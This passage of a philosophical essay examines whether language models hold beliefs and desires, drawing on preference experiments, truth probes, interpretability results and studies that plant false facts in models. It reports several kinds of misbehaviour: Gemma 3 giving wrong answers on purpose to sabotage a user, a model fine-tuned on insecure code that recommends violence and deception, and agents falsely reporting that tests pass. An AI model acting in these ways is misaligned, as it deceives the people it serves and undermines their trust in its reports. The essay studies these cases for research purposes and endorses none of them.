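Sometimes a model's own explanation provides the evidence. In another test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help to build a weapon, and allowed only a single-letter reply. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter, which looks like sabotage, and then explained that it had meant to disrupt the user's plan. A system that wanted to fool the user wouldn't say so. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was torn between refusing and following the format instruction, but they allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user and lacked the skill.

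### Two unknowns

Smith and colleagues explain why these cases are so hard by adapting the idea that beliefs, desires and actions form a triad, so that anyone who knows two can usually work out the third. An observer can more or less take an animal's desires for granted, since most of what animals do serves feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, and can then infer its beliefs from its actions. But a language model's desires are as uncertain as its beliefs, so the observer knows only its actions.

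An observer is in the same position if they see Ann turn left without knowing where she thinks the bank is or whether she wants to reach it. An interpreter could add the assumption that Ann roughly believes what she sees. That assumption is harder to apply to a model, because a description of a situation in its instructions may be evidence about the world or an invitation to pretend.

Some of the remaining indeterminacy is harmless. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and realises that they have left their keycard at home. It is a fact that this person believed the keycard was at home, but there may be no fact about whether they believed it was on the bed, on some flat surface or in a coat pocket. Many of a model's beliefs are probably like this. It matters much more whether a model that reports a successful test wants the software to work or wants approval,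 because those desires lead to different actions when nobody is checking.

### Do models have stable preferences?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for us to explain them best as promoting goals. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure something close to this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They presented models with pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives, and asked which the model preferred. They put the question many times and in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. Then they fitted a utility function to the answers, in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and some random variation σ, and

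$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is better by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for instance, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The more capable the model, the better a utility function fitted its preferences. The preferences of the largest models formed a cycle, with *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, less than 1 per cent of the time. A model that chose between each pair at random would produce a cycle for a quarter of all triples. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

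Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They tested three assumptions behind studies that use surveys to find out which culture's values a model shares: that a model's apparent values stay the same when the format of the question changes, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a given culture. All three failed. Small changes in how they presented a question could change the preferences a model expressed.

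These results are compatible. A model that always chooses the first option will, over both orders, choose *x* half the time and *y* half the time, so the fitted function represents it as indifferent, which is a coherent attitude. But the order of the options predicts every answer, which the supposed indifference cannot do. The coherence comes from averaging, much as averaging makes Becker's crowd of random shoppers look like one sensible consumer. Large models clearly do more than follow position, since a position rule could not produce strong preferences over many outcomes. Still, a good fit to averaged answers doesn't show that any single answer expresses a preference.

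A forced choice can also make a model seem to have a preference it lacks. A model that regards all lives as equal still has to name one of the options, and a slight tilt towards one country's name would then look like a view about what its people are worth. To find out whether GPT-4o valued Japanese lives ten times as highly, one would need to check whether the same ratio appeared elsewhere, for example when the model allocated medical supplies or advised a charity. If it didn't, the best theory of GPT-4o's behaviour would include a quirk in how it answers this kind of question, but no such desire. People's answers also change with the wording of a question, and interpretivists still attribute to them the preferences that survive rewording.

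Models do better on tasks where one can say exactly what having a belief would involve. In *Do LLMs have beliefs*, Wilder reports work with a student, Khurram Yamin, on simple decisions in which a model has evidence about an unknown fact and chooses from a short list of acts. If a model has a belief that guides its choices, that belief should sum up all its information. For example, among the days on which a model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it should recommend an umbrella equally often on those that turn out wet and those that stay dry. If it recommended one more often on the wet days, it would be using information that its stated belief left out. Wilder reports that language models, especially the strong ones, come close to meeting conditions of this sort. This is better evidence of belief than a survey, because it connects what a model says with what it chooses. But the work covers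 only simple tasks, and Wilder thinks more complicated ones will be a much harder test.

### Who has the attitudes?

A popular network takes part in many conversations at once. Suppose one user tells it that Lu is a professor and another tells it that Lu is a plumber. If the network itself is the believer, it seems to believe both. In *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*, Goldstein and Lederman argue against attributing beliefs and desires to the network as a whole. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarise their view in *Where is the Mind?*, we should look for entities whose behaviour can be predicted from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The whole network behaves too differently in different settings to qualify. In the comment on pauldfr's post, Goldstein says that each conversation is its own agent, and that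 it is misguided to look for one set of attitudes belonging to the whole network.

Chalmers agrees that the network isn't what a user talks to. He points out that it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the user's interlocutor seems to learn things. The hardware is no better a candidate, since a server in New York may produce one reply and a server in Texas the next, and a single chip may serve many users at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes Chalmers's comparison of the interlocutor to an online shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world. The customer still has one cart, and it really contains what the customer put in it.

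Attributing attitudes to each conversation separately removes the contradiction about Lu. It also removes some of the inconsistency in the preference experiments, because the experimenters pooled answers from separate conversations. But if each question starts a new conversation and each conversation is a new agent, then every agent makes just one choice, which has nothing to conflict with. Its coherence is then as trivial as the lectern's. Goldstein and Lederman's view therefore needs its condition against dividing the system too finely. Preference experiments would bear on the view more directly if researchers asked many questions within each long conversation and measured how consistent the answers were.

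The philosopher Jonathan Birch divides the system even more finely. He thinks a conversation is too loosely connected to contain a lasting subject, because little besides the transcript carries over from one run of the network to the next, and he calls the impression of a persisting partner an illusion. This may be a reasonable worry about consciousness, which is his concern. But an interpretivist who applied his view to belief would have almost nothing to interpret, since a single run produces at most one word.

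Beckmann and Butlin argue that this literature has paid too little attention to the character, or persona, that a model adopts. A conversation can be as inconsistent as a network, because a polite assistant may start to behave like somebody else halfway through if a user finds a way round the model's training. They therefore suggest two further candidates, the character within one conversation and the character across all the conversations in which it appears.

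The best behavioural evidence for characters comes from experiments that made one worse. Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, when they asked it about matters unrelated to code, it sometimes expressed hostility to humanity, recommended violence or gave deceptive advice. A control model trained on secure code did not. We could have predicted this by supposing that the training had brought out a malicious character, since someone who knowingly writes dangerous code may well be malicious in other ways, but not from a list of habits about code. So attributing values to a character improves prediction across a wide range of conversations.

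This suggests that different attitudes belong at different levels. The helpful assistant's wish to be useful and its reluctance to help with crimes appear in nearly all its conversations, so it makes sense to attribute them to the character. The belief that Lu is a professor appears in one conversation, so it makes sense to attribute it to that conversation. The case for attributing either kind of attitude to the network is weakest, because the network can produce the malicious character as well as the helpful one. Beckmann and Butlin lend this division some support by saying that language models may host several minds, of several kinds. The division also affects how to interpret the experiments on preferences. A preference that varies between conversations but is stable within each can still be real and belong to the conversations. If it varies with the order of the options even within a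 conversation, nothing has that preference.

Some services switch a conversation from one network to another partway through, for example when a question needs a model that reasons at greater length. Chalmers treats the whole thread as one interlocutor. Beckmann and Butlin count two, at least if beliefs are inner representations, because the new network must build its own inner states from the transcript and may build different ones. Someone who counts only behaviour has no reason to agree with them as long as the replies keep fitting the same beliefs and desires. Suppose the first network was about to suggest a lemon cake and the second suggests a fruit salad, which is just as safe for Bea. Ana would notice nothing odd. Whether her assistant changed its mind or was replaced by a new one depends on whether facts about the inside of the system count.

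## What a language model's internal states settle about its beliefs

A language model's internal states are far easier to examine than Ana's. Researchers can record every number the network computes while it processes a sentence, change any of these numbers and run the network again. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. The activations depend on the input, whereas the network's weights stay the same after training.

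### A board game without a board

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The model never saw a board and nobody told it the rules, but it learned to propose mostly legal moves. To find out how, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that receive the model's activations but not the text, to predict whether a given square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

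A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the model uses it. Even if the activations recorded only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from the list. To test whether the model uses the information, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that a probe read a black square as white. The model switched to moves that suited the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board.

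Goldstein and Levinstein use such results to argue that language models meet conditions from five theories of what it takes for an inner state to represent something.

| Theory | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | The state carries information about what it represents | Probes can read the Othello board from the activations |
| Causal | The state affects behaviour | Changing the activations changes the moves |
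| Folk-psychological | States combine as they do in ordinary reasoning | A network learning clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, first memorised examples and then found a general method |
| Structural | Relations among the states mirror relations among the things | After a few examples linking names to colour codes for reds, GPT-3 could do the same for blues |
| Teleological | A process of selection gave the state its function | Training keeps the weights that reduce errors |

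The structural evidence is weakest on what the states refer to. In a related test, experimenters showed GPT-3 small grids and asked which direction a marked cell was in. After a few examples, it also handled rotated grids, where "left" no longer matched the left-hand side. So the model seems to have learned how the directions relate to one another. But a system that had only these relations could just as easily be using "left" to mean up, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure alone leaves open what a state refers to. They also do not conclude that models have beliefs and desires, because nearly every theory of these requires stable dispositions to act as well.

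### Four conditions for a belief

A network that tracks a game board has something like beliefs about that board. To find beliefs on any subject, researchers look for a way that networks mark sentences as true or false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) proposes four conditions for calling such a marker belief-like, and a marker can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

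- Accuracy requires the marker to be mostly right about questions that the model ought to get right. Suppose a model answers questions about capital cities well, but its supposed marker is wrong about half of them. The marker can't explain the good answers, so it fails.
- Coherence requires the marks to fit together. A marker fails if it marks both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.
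- Uniformity requires the same marker to work across subjects. One that works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities fails.
- Use requires the model to rely on the marker in deciding what to write. Suppose someone is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model's advice never changes after interventions like this, the marker fails.

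Accuracy is a form of charity, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, though it is closer to Davidson's version than to Lewis's. They grant that it might be more attractive philosophically to require only beliefs that are reasonable given the model's training data, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. Coherence is structural rationality. Interpretivists have least reason to accept uniformity. A network that marked truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another could still keep track of both, and Herrmann and Levinstein include the condition largely because researchers could do little with a representation that varied from one subject to another.

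No condition is enough by itself. Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that had learned one of these properties instead of truth would be just as accurate. Checking for coherence doesn't rule out such a probe either, since most Westerners' beliefs about settled facts are fairly coherent too.

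### The trouble with "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, where guessing would score about 50.

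Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler later offered an account that explains how this can happen. They model the activations for a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here μ is the average for statements on that topic, τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and *p* is 1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it contains a "not". The general truth direction *t*<sub>G</sub> is the same for both kinds of statement, while *t*<sub>P</sub> flips when the statement is negated. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements can't separate the two directions, so it looks along their sum. Relative to the average, a true negated statement then gets the score

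$$(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If *t*<sub>P</sub> is the longer of the two, this is negative, and the probe classifies the true statement as false.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. Between the fourth and tenth layers, the same probes labelled almost all true negated statements false and almost all false ones true. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds of statement well.

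Later probes are trained on negated statements from the start, and they transfer much better. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction to four sets of 354 statements about cities and Spanish translations, half of them negated, then applied it without further training to 15 versions of the model Qwen3-32B. A randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one at least 94 per cent of the time, and the probe still worked after the model was fine-tuned. It is still not reliable enough to use as a lie detector on single statements, because with a threshold strict enough to let through only 1 per cent of the false statements, it typically recognised half of the true ones.

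It is also uncertain what these probes detect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain sentences also work on sentences in chat format, but warns that they may track how coherent or likely a sentence is. It also reports that when models played people from other eras, the direction that marked what those people believed was almost at right angles to the truth direction. A model playing a role may therefore represent what its character would endorse separately from what it represents as true.

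Probes can also look for degrees of belief. Suppose a machine prints letters and is always in one of three hidden states, each of which makes different letters more likely. Someone who knows how the machine works can use the letters to keep a running estimate of its state, such as 70 per cent for the first, 20 for the second and 10 for the third. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that probes could read estimates like these from ordinary language models for 40 such processes, and did so better than one would expect if the models tracked only which letter was likely to come next. This is good evidence that the models contain this information, although probes alone don't show that they use it.

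### A log of thoughts

A truth probe tests one sentence at a time. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets the more ambitious goal of explaining AI systems' mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes. The central challenge is what he calls thought logging, which means keeping a running list of everything important that a system believes and wants. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 0.8 confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of moving it there.

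Chalmers presents the problem of working out a network's attitudes as a version of Lewis's problem about Karl. Nobody could have all the physical facts about a real Karl, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a network. They still lack a reliable way to infer its attitudes from these facts. They need to identify propositions as well as active concepts, because a network in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". They also need to identify the system's attitude to each proposition, since believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

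Each existing method supplies part of this. Researchers have edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised tourists to fly to Rome to see it. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit had not produced a coherent belief. Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations as a short list of active features out of millions of possible ones, but these features mostly represent concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than whole propositions. Probes can decode some propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but training them requires many cases where the truth is already known. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

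A method that identified only a model's beliefs would still help a great deal, because observers would then have only its desires to infer. If an agent reports that a program passes its tests, and a reliable probe shows that the agent represents this claim as false, observers can rule out an honest mistake.

### Forty-five thousand readings of one tiny network

A probe sorts a network's activations into two groups, and researchers label one of them "true" because most of the sentences in it are true. Someone could insist that the network believes the sentences in the other group and acts against its beliefs. The network's internal states don't rule this out. Only the principle of charity does, as with the perverse reading of the registers in Ann's head.

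Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, took a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, which should be on if exactly one input is on. A network can compute this in several ways. One is to check whether at least one input is on and then whether both are. Another is to check whether only the first is on and then whether only the second is. Méloux and colleagues asked which method the network uses and which parts of it carry out that method.

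They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give every right answer on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". A neuron can have more than one such interpretation. Suppose a neuron adds up its two inputs, so that its value is 0 if both are off, 1 if one is on and 2 if both are on. An interpreter who counts both 1 and 2 as "on" will read the neuron as "or", while one who counts only 2 as "on" will read it as "and". What later neurons do rules out some of these readings, but an average of about 536 remained per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

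Working in the other direction, Méloux and colleagues searched for sets of neurons that could be carrying out the two methods just described. They counted a match only if changing those neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the method. They found 159 matches, some for each method. None of these totals includes readings that merely swap 0 and 1, the kind of simple relabelling that turns Ann from someone looking for the bank into someone out for a stroll.

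The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several functions at once, up to four. A network that computes more functions with the same number of neurons may allow fewer alternative readings, and a language model computes a great many functions. But Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show that it does.

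Some of this variety probably involves no conflict, since a network can contain two routes to the same answer. The different readings of a single circuit are more troubling, because they conflict about what the same neurons stand for. An interpretivist can still apply the usual treatment of ties. Every reading agrees about when the output should be on, so the network determinately distinguishes those cases, and only the description of the steps in between is indeterminate. Similarly, if there were no fact about how Ana added up a restaurant bill, that would do little to weaken our confidence in her beliefs about the bill.

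### Mappings that do the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. They consider sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". An algorithm for this might store one fact, whether the giver was named first or second, and answer with the other friend. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers look for a mapping, a rule that re-describes a layer's activations so that one part of the new description holds that fact. They then run the network on a second sentence in which the other friend is the giver, and copy that part from the second run into the first. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer to the first sentence should change from "Juana" to "Kristi".

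Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which do little more than rotate the activations. Sutter and colleagues ask what happens without this restriction, and prove that under five assumptions a perfect mapping always exists:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
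- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network already performs the task.

The last assumption limits the result to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. For example, the theorem implies that a chess program fits every algorithm that would make the same moves, provided the algorithm's steps can be matched to the program's layers.

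This is roughly because each layer still contains the whole input. A flexible enough mapping can recover the sentence, compute the fact about the giver, and set activations so that later layers give the required answer. Like the clever Othello probe, the mapping does the computation that researchers hoped to find in the network. Putnam used a similar trick to argue that a warming rock runs any program.

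The experiments support this. With non-linear mappings, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. One model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but a powerful mapping fitted it almost perfectly from the start. Linear mappings approached a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained. The non-linear mapping failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in its training.

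One reply is therefore to restrict the mappings. Sutter and colleagues are drawn to linear ones, because these succeeded more as the network itself improved, but say they can't formally justify the restriction. Some features also seem to have a non-linear form inside networks, so allowing only linear mappings would miss them. An interpretivist can instead treat the mapping as part of the interpretation and count its complexity against it, much as a long list of exceptions counts against a description of a pattern. A mapping that works only for the names it was trained on doesn't improve predictions for new ones, and a mapping that runs the algorithm itself is no shorter than the algorithm. This excludes the random networks without assuming that everything is linear.

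Another reply is to require that the network use the state. This rules out probes that merely recover the input, but Méloux and colleagues' 159 matches all passed a causal test perfectly. Requiring causal use therefore leaves fewer candidates, but still more than one, and they suggest combining several criteria.

### Belief or acceptance?

Some differences between attitudes may not show up in a single inner state. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of believing something and accepting it, as a barrister accepts that a client is innocent. An acceptance affects what a system does, can be about many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so it might meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Unlike acceptance, belief stays much the same across contexts and responds to evidence, and Friedman and Duede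 think current probes are too coarse to detect this.

Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find the concepts they look for. Othello probes give very different results depending on whether researchers ask if a square is black or white or if it belongs to the player about to move. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where critics complained that colleagues were studying circuits without studying behaviour. Nobody could discover flight by examining an ostrich feather, because one has to see birds fly before asking what feathers contribute.

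Friedman and Duede recommend starting with what models do in varied conversations, with different tools, instructions and amounts of earlier text. In an experiment they cite, researchers asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics, then watched whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had read or argued about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. The researchers could observe this without examining the models' internal states. Friedman and Duede do not reject methods that examine those states, but they deny that these are the main way to learn what models believe.

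This seems right about the order of discovery. In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein could reasonably say that researchers had little behavioural evidence about language models and perfect access to their internal states. Software agents have since supplied much more behavioural evidence. But that evidence can also fail to settle what a model believes, and researchers can change the circumstances and probe the network at the same time.

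### Cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) come close to doing this in *Believe It or Not*. They planted false facts in language models, including 24 in Llama 3.3 70B, and tested how deeply the models held them. The facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). Another was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

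They planted each fact in three ways. They stated it in the model's instructions, edited the part of the network that seemed to store the true fact, or trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the false fact for granted. They then tested three things:

- Does the model apply the fact where nobody mentions it? They asked for code for a smart oven, for example, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
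- Does the fact survive a challenge? They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against it for four rounds.
- Do the activations for the planted fact look like those for facts the model learned normally?

Editing the network worked badly throughout. Instructions and training on invented documents both led models to apply the false fact, unless it was absurd. When challenged, models given the fact only in their instructions often gave it up, while models trained on the documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made no consistent difference.

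A standard truth probe missed this difference. For both methods, it usually classified the planted fact as true and the real one as false. That supports Friedman and Duede, since the models that merely had instructions behaved more like someone accepting a claim than like someone believing it. (The evidence isn't conclusive. If Ana's flatmate tells her that the milk is finished and then tells her not to trust that, she may drop a belief that she really had.)

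A more demanding probe did better. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that it already knew, and trained probes to separate true from false, each time leaving out one topic for testing. On the omitted topics, the probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, including those planted through instructions. They failed only on the most plausible facts from the invented documents, which were all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. So inner methods can detect differences that Friedman and Duede doubted they could, though behaviour showed which differences to look for.

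A probe can detect that a fact was planted without detecting that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the demanding probes responded partly to how normal a sentence seemed. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which may have helped the probe pick out the planted facts. Stubbornness is also different from belief. A model that keeps giving the planted cake temperature through four rounds of good arguments is consistent across contexts, but it responds poorly to evidence, and responding to evidence was the other mark of belief. People with entrenched opinions also respond poorly to evidence, yet an interpreter still counts them as believers.

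The tests agree on the plausible facts. The model applies them, defends them, and represents them in a way that probes can't distinguish from ordinary knowledge, so an interpretivist has little reason to deny that it believes them. But the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, then correctly identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text. If no interpretation does better than the rest, it is indeterminate which law the model believes. One could also say that it believes different laws in different tasks, like a student who uses a formula in homework but would reject it in an argument.
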